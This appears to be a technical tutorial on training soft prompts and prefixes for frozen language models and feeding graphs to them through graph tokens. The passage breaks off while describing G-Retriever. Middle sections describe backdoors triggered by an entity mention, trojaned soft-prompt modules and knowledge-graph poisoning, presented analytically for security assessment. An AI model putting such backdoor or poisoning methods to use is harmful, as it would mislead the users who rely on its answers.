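# Soft prompts for frozen language models: how to build them, connect graphs through them, and test them against attack

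## Soft prompts, frozen models, graphs and attacks: the basic ideas

A soft prompt is a short run of trained vectors placed in front of the input of a large language model whose weights stay fixed. Unlike the words of an ordinary prompt, which a person chooses, these vectors are found by an optimisation procedure and match no word in the model's vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the simplest version of the method, which developers still use to fit a general model to a narrow job. For example, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) presents soft prompts that bring a small model's ratings of chatbot replies closer to those of human annotators.

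A soft prompt's vectors can differ from one input to the next. A small neural network can compute them from an image, or from a graph such as a citation network, which gives a text-only model access to data that is awkward to write out in words. Because people can't read vectors the way they read sentences, a developer has to test a soft prompt to find out whether it works or whether somebody has tampered with it.

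### From text to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) starts from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A language model keeps a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It looks up the row for each token in the text, which is called the token's embedding. In a current model of about eight billion parameters, *d* may be 4,096.

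The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one, computed partly from the vectors at other positions by a weighted mixing called attention. The output vectors are called hidden states. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can use the whole input. The model computes the next token from that position's hidden state in the final layer.

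*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) formalises the last step as a linear map that turns the final hidden state, a vector of *d* numbers, into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so changing the final hidden state can change the answer.

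### Where the soft prompt enters

The soft prompt goes in after the embedding lookup and before the first transformer layer. If the text has embeddings e₁ to eₙ and the soft prompt has vectors p₁ to pₘ, the backbone (the large pretrained model that receives the prompt) processes the sequence

(p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ), or for short [soft prompt; embedded text].

Every pᵢ has the same width *d* as a token embedding, so the model's layers process it the same way. Through attention, it can influence every later position, including the one where the model predicts the answer. Unlike a text prompt, which can only use the finite set of vectors in the embedding matrix, a soft prompt can use any vector in the embedding space.

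A soft prompt has few parameters. Lester and colleagues compare a five-vector prompt, which has 20,480 parameters, with the largest T5 model, an encoder-decoder model from Google that has 11 billion. The vectors can go at the front of the input or elsewhere. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, inserts them between the image and the words.

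### Training through a frozen backbone

A frozen model's weights do not change during training. Training a soft prompt for it starts like any other training. The developer feeds in an example and computes a loss from the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Here the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Janusko and colleagues include only the human rating and the end-of-sequence marker in this sum, leaving out the question and the soft prompt.

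Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find how a small change in each pᵢ would change the loss. This calculation uses the backbone's weights, because they determine how a change at the input affects later layers, but it does not need to alter them.

A model with a single weight shows the distinction. Suppose the output is *w* × *p*, with the weight *w* frozen at 2, the prompt *p* starting at 1, and a target of 6. The squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Its slope with respect to *p* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, where the last factor of 2 is the frozen weight. A step of 0.1 against the slope moves *p* to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the error to 0.64. The error also has a slope of −8 with respect to *w*, but training never applies it, so *w* stays at 2.

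In a real backbone, the same product runs through dozens of layers, so freezing saves less computation than one might expect. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* compares soft prompts with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the layers, and notes that the gradient crosses every frozen block in both cases. With a soft prompt, the gradient has to travel all the way back to the input before it reaches anything trainable.

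Freezing the language model means that one copy can serve many tasks, each with its own small file of vectors, and removing the vectors gives back the original model exactly. Freezing can also preserve abilities the model already has. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues used captioned images to train an image encoder that feeds a seven-billion-parameter language model. Without further training, the system answered 29.5% of questions about images correctly when the language model had been kept frozen, and 24.0% when it had been trained along with the encoder.

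Their system also shows how a soft prompt can depend on the input. The encoder turns each image into a vector, a linear map projects that vector to the combined width of two token embeddings, and the system places the resulting two vectors before the text. Gradients pass back through the frozen language model to those two vectors and then to the encoder, whose weights are updated. The soft prompt module is whatever the developer trains to produce the soft prompt. It can be a table of vectors or a network, and the network can take a graph as input instead of an image.

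### Graphs with text, and one step of message passing

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a text-attributed graph, the nodes, and sometimes the edges, carry text. Examples include papers with abstracts joined by citations, products with descriptions joined by purchases, and the entities and relations of a knowledge graph. *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on language models that take graph input, describes such a graph by its nodes, edges, texts and a table of features, which contains the vector a text encoder produced from each node's text. One of the graphs it tests, the citation network Cora, has 2,708 papers in seven classes.

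A developer can give a graph to a language model as a written list of nodes and edges, called a verbalised graph, but large graphs produce long lists. In the question-answering benchmark from *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024), the knowledge graphs from one source average about 1,371 nodes and 4,252 edges each. The alternative is to compress the graph into vectors with a graph encoder, usually a graph neural network.

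Such a network works by message passing. At each step, it replaces every node's vector with a combination of that vector and its neighbours' vectors. In a simple example, the combination is a plain average, and the graph has three papers, A, B and C, with edges A–B and B–C. Each paper has two features, the first for how much its text concerns chemistry and the second for how much it concerns biology.

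| Node | Features from its own text | Average taken over | After one step | After one step, if C's features were (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | A, B | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| B | (0, 3) | A, B, C | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| C | (6, 0) | B, C | (3, 1.5) | (0, 4.5) |

Paper B's own text is about biology, but after one step its neighbours make its chemistry value larger than its biology value. The last column shows that rewriting C changes B's vector from (3, 1) to (1, 3), even though B's own text stays the same. Deleting the edge B–C would also change B's vector, to (1.5, 1.5). A second step would carry C's influence to A, two edges away. Working networks use hundreds of features without such readable meanings and multiply the vectors by trained weights at each step, but influence spreads in the same way. This matters for security because an attacker may be able to affect one node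 by changing another.

### Two places to put a prompt

To pass the example graph to a language model, a developer can average the three new vectors into one, (2.5, 1.33), and send it through a projector. This small network maps the average to the width of the backbone's embeddings. Its output is a graph token, a soft prompt vector computed from a graph. He and colleagues place a graph token before the verbalised graph and the question, so the backbone receives the graph as both a vector and text. If C is rewritten, the average becomes (0.83, 3) and the graph token changes too.

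A graph prompt enters earlier, at the input of the graph encoder, and needs no language model. In *Universal Prompt Tuning for Graph Neural Networks*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) freeze a pretrained graph encoder and train a small output layer for the task and one vector *p*, which they add to the features of every node. With *p* = (0, 1), paper A's features become (3, 1), B's (0, 4) and C's (6, 1), and message passing then runs as before. The vector *p* has the width of the node features and is the same for every graph, whereas a graph token has the width of a word embedding and differs from graph to graph.

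The literature uses these names inconsistently. He and colleagues call their graph token a "graph prompt", while *BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on systems of this type, calls it a "soft KG prompt" (KG stands for knowledge graph). The kind of prompt a paper is describing depends on which frozen network receives the vector.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a widely used vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, which divides them first by timing (NIST, 2025). An evasion attack changes an input after training, often only slightly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker inserts or alters training examples (data poisoning) or alters the model's parameters (model poisoning). Researchers who study retrieval systems also use "poisoning"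 for changes to the stored data these systems retrieve, even long after training. Lyu and colleagues use the word this way for knowledge graphs.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. NIST gives the example of a small white square added to an image. A backdoor stays hidden only if the trigger is rare in normal use and the model behaves well without it. But the trigger can look ordinary. In the attacks that Lyu and colleagues study, the trigger is the mention of a particular entity in a question, so an ordinary user can set off the backdoor by asking about that entity, and the attacker doesn't need to control what the user types.

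Access describes what the attacker knows about the system. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture and weights, and can compute gradients through the model. Soft prompts are trained with the same calculation but for a different goal, and freezing the backbone does not make it any harder. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access covers the cases between, such as knowing the training data but not the model. Such an attacker can build a substitute model, craft the attack on it and hope that the attack also works on the original.

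What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what they can change in it. Lyu and colleagues assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the system but cannot change the backbone's weights or the user's question. They present this as a worst case for analysis, and an attack that succeeds under those conditions does not show that an outsider could do the same to a deployed product.

### Measuring an attack

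Two measures recur in this research: clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that the attacker has not altered, and a backdoor that lowers it noticeably is easier to spot. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that yield the attacker's outcome, but papers define it differently. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues report the fraction of nodes whose predictions change, among those the model classified correctly before the attack. For attacks on edges, they calculate the fraction over all targeted nodes. Lyu and colleagues report the fraction of questions about the trigger entity whose answers contain a target string or, when the goal is to make the system refuse, a typical refusal word.

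Success rates from different papers are comparable only when they define success the same way, because different definitions can give very different rates. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 inputs right, an attack makes 20 of those 80 wrong, and only five of the 100 answers are the one the attacker wanted. The success rate is 25% if it measures the share of correct predictions that the attack changed, but 5% if it measures the share of all answers that match the attacker's target. Detecting refusals by matching strings adds another error, since a reply can contain a refusal word and still answer the question.

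### What an attacker might change

NIST also sorts attackers by whether they control the training data, the model, the outside resources a system reads while running, or only the queries they send. A system that feeds graphs to a language model has at least eight parts where an attacker's control could matter.

| Part | Who could change it | When | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node text | Whoever writes it, such as an author, a seller or a wiki editor | Before or after training | Poisoning if before, evasion if after |
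| Edges | Anyone able to add a citation, link or purchase; the database's owner | Before or after training | Poisoning if before, evasion if after |
| Label list (the candidate answers in the prompt) | The application's developer, or anyone who can edit the prompt template | When a query runs | Evasion |
| Training data | Contributors, annotators, owners of websites that developers scrape | Before or during training | Poisoning, including backdoors |
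| Retrieved knowledge graph | An outside provider, a public editor, someone in the data pipeline | After training, before the question arrives | Poisoning of stored data |
| Released soft prompt module | Its publisher, or an intruder in the repository that hosts it | Before the developer downloads it | Backdoor (a trojaned module) |
| Released backbone | Its publisher, or someone who alters and republishes it | Before anyone trains a module for it | Backdoor in the backbone |
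| Serving endpoint | The operator or an intruder; outsiders can only send queries | While the system is in use | Conventional intrusion; evasion through queries |

Of these parts, node text, edges and retrieved knowledge graphs are the easiest for an attacker to reach, because many public graphs accept text and links from strangers. The label list is the hardest to reach. Someone who can edit it can probably edit the rest of the prompt too, so an experiment that shuffles the labels is more useful for measuring how brittle a model is than for simulating a likely attack.

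### Two meanings of "frozen"

In work on training, "frozen" refers to the backbone, whose weights stay fixed while the soft prompt module is trained. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also named their system *Frozen*. In some attack studies, "frozen" refers to the soft prompt module instead. Lyu and colleagues define two settings. In the "frozen" setting, the module is fixed and clean, and the attacker can alter only the knowledge graph. In the "trojaned" setting, the attacker also controls the module before its release, and the user may later train it further on clean data. The attacker does not change the backbone's weights in either setting.

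In a reported result, "frozen" can therefore mean that the attacker never altered the module, or only that nobody updated the language model. The second meaning does not imply safety, because a backdoor introduced into the backbone before its release stays there when the weights are frozen.

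## Training a soft prompt for a frozen language model

Before training a soft prompt, a developer chooses how many vectors it will have, what values they start from and where in the input they go. Three methods from 2021 differ in what they train. Prompt tuning, from Lester and colleagues, trains vectors at the input only. Prefix tuning trains vectors at every layer, and P-tuning trains a small second network that produces the input vectors.

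### Length, starting values and position

Lester and colleagues tried lengths of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors on T5 models of five sizes. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, but using more than 20 brought only small gains. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, gave strong results with a single vector. A short prompt also trains faster. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the 11-billion-parameter model took about 21 minutes to converge with one vector and nearly four hours with 100.

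The best prompt length depends on the task. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, found that test scores improved as the prompt grew to about 10 positions for describing a small table in words, and to about 200 for summarising a news article. Longer prompts had lower training loss but slightly lower test scores, a sign of overfitting.

Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts that started from random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the task's answer labels. If a task's answers are "true" and "false", the label method starts two of the prompt's vectors as the embeddings of those words. Labels worked best and random numbers worst in the smaller models, but the differences vanished at 11 billion parameters.

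Most developers put the vectors at the front. When Li and Liang also tried placing trained vectors between the input and the output, their best score on restaurant descriptions fell from 69.7 to 67.9 BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference texts. They attribute the drop to the model working from left to right, which lets vectors in the middle affect the output but not how the model processes the input.

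### The training run

Prompt tuning treats the soft prompt as a matrix P with *p* rows, one per vector, and *d* columns. For an input X with the correct answer y₁, …, y_T, the loss is

L(P) = −Σₜ log Pr(yₜ | P, X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The developer puts the same P in front of every example in a batch. Lester and colleagues trained P for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step, and kept the version that scored best on held-out data. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was 0.3, compared with 0.001 when they fine-tuned the whole model. They chose the prompt tuning settings after 40 search trials, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.5.

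The backbone's earlier training also affects the result. The original T5 had learned to fill gaps in text, with special marker tokens in every input and output. When it was frozen, several mid-sized versions never produced a valid answer label on many tasks and scored zero. Lester and colleagues avoided this by giving T5 one extra training run of 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation before freezing it. Models that already generate text from left to right don't need this step.

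### Storing prompts and serving many tasks

The finished prompt is a file of *p* × *d* numbers. One batch can contain requests for different tasks, each with its own prompt, because they all run through the same weights. Li and Liang proposed giving each user a separate prefix, which would let an operator add or delete one user's data without changing anyone else's. Because the files are so small, they are easy to share, even when they contain a hidden backdoor.

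Several prompts for the same task can also be combined into an ensemble. Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each task in SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, and took the majority answer. The ensemble scored 91.3, compared with an average of 90.5 for the individual prompts and 91.0 for the best one. The five prompts shared one 42-gigabyte copy of the model, whereas a conventional ensemble would have needed five copies.

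### Prefix tuning and P-tuning

Prefix tuning works on the inputs to attention. In each layer, every position has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A position's output is a weighted average of the values, where the weights depend on how well its query matches each key. While generating text, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory as the KV cache.

In prompt tuning, the frozen layers compute the soft prompt's keys and values from the input vectors. In prefix tuning, the developer trains those keys and values directly. Li and Liang write the activations hᵢ at position *i*, over all layers together, as

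hᵢ = P[i], if *i* is a prefix position;
hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₍<ᵢ₎), otherwise,

where zᵢ is the token at position *i* and LM is the frozen model. The prefix is the same for every input, and the model computes everything after it as usual. Any soft prompt can therefore take the form of a prefix: the developer runs it through the model and saves the keys and values. The reverse isn't true, since many prefixes contain keys and values that no input vectors would produce.

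In Li and Liang's tests on GPT-2, training the full prefix worked much better than training only the input vectors. The full prefix scored 69.7 on the restaurant task, while input vectors alone scored 62.2 at best. Lester and colleagues later got good results from input vectors alone, but with larger models and on tasks with mostly short answers.

Training the prefix P directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix P′ and a feed-forward network, with P[i] = MLP(P′[i]). After training, they kept only P. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that this works because the network gives the keys and values a shared structure, which reduces the number of examples needed to estimate them.

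P-tuning came from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*. They were reacting to how fragile hand-written prompts are: adding the single word "In" before the blank raised one model's accuracy on a set of location questions from 31.4% to 51.1%. P-tuning places trained vectors around the input x and the target y, following a template:

h₀, …, hᵢ, e(x), hᵢ₊₁, …, hₘ, e(y).

Here e(·) is the ordinary embedding lookup. An LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, runs over the prompt in both directions, and a small feed-forward network turns its output into the vectors. Producing the vectors this way ties them to one another during training. Afterwards the developer saves the vectors and discards both networks. Liu and colleagues also leave some real tokens in the template, such as a question mark after a sentence the model has to judge.

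On a test of factual recall with a frozen 11-billion-parameter model, P-tuning raised accuracy from 23.1% with hand-written prompts to 64.2%. The method's SuperGLUE results don't show how well it works on a frozen model, because in those experiments the backbone was trained together with the prompt.

### Counting the parameters

The usual alternative to all three methods is LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to give W + BA. If W is a square matrix of width 4,096 and the rank is 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

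The table gives the sizes for a backbone with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, assuming that keys and values are also 4,096 wide.

| Method | Calculation | Numbers to store | File size at 16 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 | 0.16 MB |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors, after training | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 | 0.16 MB |
| Prefix tuning, 20 positions | 20 × 2 × 32 × 4,096 | 5,242,880 | 10.5 MB |
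| LoRA, rank 8, two matrices per layer | 2 × 32 × 65,536 | 4,194,304 | 8.4 MB |

The prefix is 64 times as large as the soft prompt because it has a key and a value in each of the 32 layers. Many recent models use narrower keys and values to save memory. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, they are a quarter of the full width, so the same 20-position prefix would have 1,310,720 numbers.

Published parameter counts can overstate the size of a soft prompt, because some include the network that a developer discards after training. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) lists 53.1 million trainable parameters for P-tuning with 100 vectors on Llama 3, but the vectors have only 409,600.

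File size also poorly predicts how much memory and computation a prompt uses when it runs. A prompt of 20 input vectors occupies 20 positions in the KV cache of every layer, as a 20-position prefix does. Processing 100 vectors adds about 1.6 trillion operations to each request on an eight-billion-parameter model, at roughly two operations per weight for each vector. In a left-to-right model, though, the keys and values of a fixed prompt at the front don't depend on what follows, so a server can compute them once and reuse them. LoRA can avoid the extra memory and computation altogether because, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes, a developer can add BA into W before deployment. The merged model then handles only one task, so a server can no longer mix tasks in a batch.

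### The case for prompt tuning in 2021

The main result from Lester and colleagues was that prompt tuning caught up with full fine-tuning as models grew. On SuperGLUE, it trailed badly in the small T5 models, but at 11 billion parameters it matched even a version of T5 that they had fine-tuned on all the tasks together, while using over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task. A prompt-tuned T5 with about 0.8 billion parameters also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given only written instructions and a few examples.

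They also tested whether freezing the backbone helps on unfamiliar material by training on questions about Wikipedia articles and testing on six other collections. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that partly match the correct one.

| Test collection | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| School textbooks (TextbookQA) | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| Biomedical papers (BioASQ) | 77.9 | 79.1 |
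| Exam passages (RACE) | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| Wikipedia relations (RE) | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Film plots (DuoRC) | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia passages needing arithmetic (DROP) | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Prompt tuning did better on four of the six, but only the textbook gain was large; the other five differences were all below two points. Li and Liang saw a similar pattern with prefixes. A model trained on news articles summarised sports articles slightly better with a prefix than after full fine-tuning. The prefix was slightly worse on the standard test, where training and test articles came from the same mix of topics.

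### Prompt tuning against LoRA now

LoRA has since become the default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "Standard" in a table of fine-tuning methods and both prompt tuning and prefix tuning "Niche", commenting that prompt tuning is weaker on complex tasks. One possible reason is that trained prompts and prefixes act through attention and don't directly adapt the feed-forward part of each layer, where many researchers suspect that models store facts (*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026).

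In the broadest recent test, Belanec and colleagues compared seven training methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, using 27 datasets. LoRA averaged 80.1, P-tuning 51.7, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix tuning 45.9. They didn't include full fine-tuning.

Those low scores probably reflect the training settings more than soft prompts themselves. The untrained model's scores average about 57, so all three soft prompt methods did worse than no training. On some tests, prompt tuning hardly changed the score. It scored 59.9 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 59.2 for the untrained model, and 0.7 on spotting duplicate questions, compared with 0.5. LoRA scored 91.1 and 88.2 on the same two tests.

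Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method. This is a twentieth of the lowest rate Lester and colleagues tried, though the two teams used different optimisers, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Belanec and colleagues suggest that soft prompts would need tuning for each dataset. Their results are good evidence that LoRA works with ordinary settings and soft prompts often don't, but much weaker evidence about how well a carefully trained soft prompt can perform.

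LoRA didn't always beat prompt tuning. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, the model scored 79.2 before training, 73.6 after prompt tuning and 69.1 after LoRA. Both methods made the model worse, and LoRA, which changed its behaviour more, lowered the score further.

### Prefixes that store long documents

A newer use for trained prefixes is answering many people's questions about the same long document, where they compete well with LoRA. Normally, the server has to hold the document's keys and values in memory, which can take tens of gigabytes. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) replaces them with a much shorter trained prefix, called a cartridge.

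Their first attempt trained the prefix to predict the document's text. It memorised the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then answered other kinds of question badly. So they had the model generate questions and answers about pieces of the document and trained the prefix on those conversations. The loss compares two versions of the same frozen model. A "teacher" has the relevant piece of text in its input, and a "student" has only the prefix Z:

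L(Z) = Σᵢ KL( F(· | text, x₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ F_Z(· | x₍<ᵢ₎) ).

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and x is the conversation. Training adjusts the prefix to make the frozen model reproduce the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, which carries more information than the single correct token.

On average across their benchmarks, the prefixes performed as well as the full document with 38.6 times less memory, and the server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The method can also handle a document longer than the model's input limit. Eyuboglu and colleagues compressed a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model that accepts at most 128,000 tokens.

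LoRA is an alternative way to store the same documents. With about 0.6 gigabytes for each method, the model translated Kalamang better with the prefix than with LoRA, by 4.5 points on chrF, a measure of character overlap. Increasing the size of the LoRA module from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes also reduced accuracy on a test of unrelated general knowledge from 54.7% to 45.3%, while accuracy fell only to 54.3% when the prefix grew to 0.96 gigabytes.

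Training a prefix to store content takes about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, whereas a graph encoder can compute graph tokens for a new graph in a single pass. Some content also compresses badly. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one prefix per document at several compression rates and tested each prefix with questions about its document.

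| What the model receives | Patient records (accuracy) | Financial reports with tables (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 2.9 |
| Full document | 87.4 | 66.8 |
| Prefix, 2× compression | 81.1 | 62.7 |
| Prefix, 20× compression | 78.9 | 45.0 |
| Prefix, 100× compression | 77.3 | 23.0 |

Compressing the patient records 100-fold lowers the score by about ten points. At the same rate, the prefix loses most of the exact table figures needed to answer the financial questions.

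The two teams got different results when they combined separately trained prefixes. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of prefixes and found that the model could answer questions that drew on both documents. Hardalov and colleagues tried it with 20 patient records. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the right patient's prefix loaded, but fell to 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which is worse than with no records at all. When they trained the prefixes with all 20 active, accuracy with everything loaded rose to 77.8%. Pairs may be an easier case than 20 at once. Anyone who plans to load prefixes from different sources together should test that exact combination.

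### Practical limits

Results still depend on the prefix's starting values in larger models. On patient records, Eyuboglu and colleagues got 29.9% accuracy when the prefix started as random numbers, 51.3% when it started as the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3% when it started from the document's opening. With a sensible start, they could train the prefix directly, without the extra network that Li and Liang needed. They also found that keeping the first key and value fixed made training more stable.

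A soft prompt uses part of the model's context, the limited number of positions it can process at once. A prompt of 20 or 100 vectors hardly matters when the limit is 128,000 positions. Length matters more for prefixes that store documents, because loading *N* prefixes of *p* positions each takes *N* × *p* positions.

Access to the model is a harder limit, because training needs gradients through the backbone and use needs a server that accepts vectors or stored keys and values. A text-only service provides neither, so in practice soft prompts are limited to open-weight models or to the company that runs the model. Upgrading the backbone also normally means retraining the prompt, because the new model may have a different width, and even at the same width its layers respond differently to the same vectors.

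### What a prefix cannot change in an attention head

Some limits follow from the mathematics of attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, start with one attention head and a prefix with a single position. Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* without the prefix, and let aᵢ be the weight it gives to the prefix once that is present. All the weights have to add up to 1, so the new weight on each part of the content is

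A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ (1 − aᵢ).

If an attention head at some position gives three words the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prefix then takes half of the total, the words are left with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. The prefix can reduce the total attention on the content, but it can't make the head give the third word more weight than the first.

The head's output changes just as simply. If tᵢ was the old output and v is the prefix's value vector, the new output is

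t′ᵢ = aᵢ v + (1 − aᵢ) tᵢ.

With tᵢ = (2, 0), v = (0, 4) and aᵢ = 0.5, the output moves to (1, 2). The content affects how far the output moves, but only the prefix determines the vector it moves towards. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) gives the same sum for longer prefixes. The input loses whatever weight the prefix gains because the two share one denominator.

Petrov and colleagues illustrated the limit with a small transformer trained only to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix tuning failed because the model's attention head still attended mostly to the smallest numbers. They also report that fine-tuning only as many weights as a prefix has parameters can be enough to learn a new task, so the shortage of parameters doesn't fully explain the failure.

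The result applies to one attention head with fixed inputs. In a deep model, the prefix changes the output of the first layer, which changes the queries and keys in the second, so later attention patterns can shift. Petrov and colleagues called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in their workshop abstract, but changed this to "potentially less expressive" in the abstract of the later conference paper.

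### Can a prompt make a frozen model compute anything?

Other theoretical results appear to point the opposite way. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* also proves that a single soft prompt vector can make a specially built transformer produce any output sequence of a given length. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a broader result, that a transformer with one attention head per layer and the right prefix can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function if its depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

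These proofs choose the frozen weights to suit the argument. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, object that nothing guarantees that ordinary training would find such weights, and they prove a result for random ones. Their network has one attention layer and a single input token *x*, and the goal is to make it output f(x) for some chosen function f that doesn't change too abruptly. They pick sample points x₁, …, xₙ with known values y₁, …, yₙ and use a classical estimate, which averages the known values and gives nearby points more weight:

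f̂(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²).

The number *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention has the same form, since it also divides a sum of values weighted by exponentials by the sum of those exponentials. Hsu and Lai solve a set of linear equations to find soft prompt vectors, one per sample point, that make the frozen layer reproduce this average. The soft prompt then works like a lookup table that interpolates between its entries.

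This doesn't contradict the formula for a single head. With one input token, there is no pattern of attention over the content to rearrange, and nearly all the attention goes to the prefix. A long prefix also has many value vectors, and the input can determine how attention divides among them. Hsu and Lai's construction depends entirely on this division varying with the input, but Petrov and colleagues found that it stayed almost constant with trained prefixes.

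For inputs that vary in eight dimensions and a function with a bounded slope, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−0.2), where n is the number of prompt vectors, so halving the bound takes a prompt 32 times as long. The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists for one small network, but not that gradient descent would find a short one for a large language model.

For trained models, it may be more useful to ask which tasks a prompt can bring out. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a well-trained model as a predictor that infers its current task from the text so far, choosing among the tasks it was trained on. A prompt acts as extra evidence, and if the target is one of those tasks, some prompt can provide enough evidence to identify it. They expect prompts to fail when the target is substantially new,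 and often when it is a mixture of several tasks.

They tested this with small networks that had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a soft prompt of six vectors made a transformer's predictions optimal and beat every sequence of six real tokens. The next target was a coin equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. An optimal predictor would start undecided between the two and settle on one after a few flips. No sequence of example flips can leave exactly two possible biases, because more evidence about a single coin normally narrows the estimate to one value. Soft prompts can put a network into states that real tokens never reach, and they improved its predictions here, but they fell short of the optimum, which methods that changed the network's weights could reach.

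## Turning a graph into a soft prompt

A table of trained vectors is the same for every input, so a network has to generate any soft prompt that describes a particular graph. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) describes such a system as ordinary soft prompting that trains a graph encoder instead of the vectors.

### Why not write the graph out as text?

Graphs are long when written out as text. The average graph in WebQSP, a set of questions about the Freebase knowledge graph that He and colleagues include in their benchmark, takes 100,627 tokens. The language model they use, Llama 2 7B, accepts 4,096. Many current models accept 128,000 or more, but they would still have to process all that text for each new graph.

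Writing a graph as text also requires listing its facts in some order, even though they have no inherent order. A developer can list five edges in 120 different orders, and each gives the language model a different input. *Talk like a Graph* (2023) found that how a graph is written as text significantly affects how well a model reasons about it. *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (2024), which introduced GraphToken, argues that there is often no clear choice of order. A graph encoder that averages over nodes avoids the problem, because an average is the same in any order.

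Adding facts to a prompt as text can make answers worse. In *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models*, Tian, Song and colleagues (2023) tested a three-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The model averaged 64.5% with the question alone and between 58.4% and 60.3% when the prompt also listed facts from a knowledge graph. The researchers attribute the drop to irrelevant facts.

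A graph token takes up one position regardless of the graph's size, and training it doesn't change the backbone's weights. The fixed length is also a limitation, because a graph of 1,000 nodes has to fit into the same few thousand numbers as a graph of five.

### One question through G-Retriever

He et al.'s G-Retriever selects a small part of the graph for each question and works on that. Suppose a user asks who won the FedEx Cup, a golf title, in 2012. Freebase records a sports title win as an extra node, labelled only with a code, that links the award, the winner and the season. In one WebQSP graph, such a node connects "FedEx Cup", "Brandt Snedeker" and "2012 PGA Tour".

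Before any question arrives, a frozen text encoder called SentenceBERT turns the text of every node and edge into a vector. It later does the same for the question:

zₙ = LM(xₙ), zₑ = LM(xₑ), z_q = LM(q).

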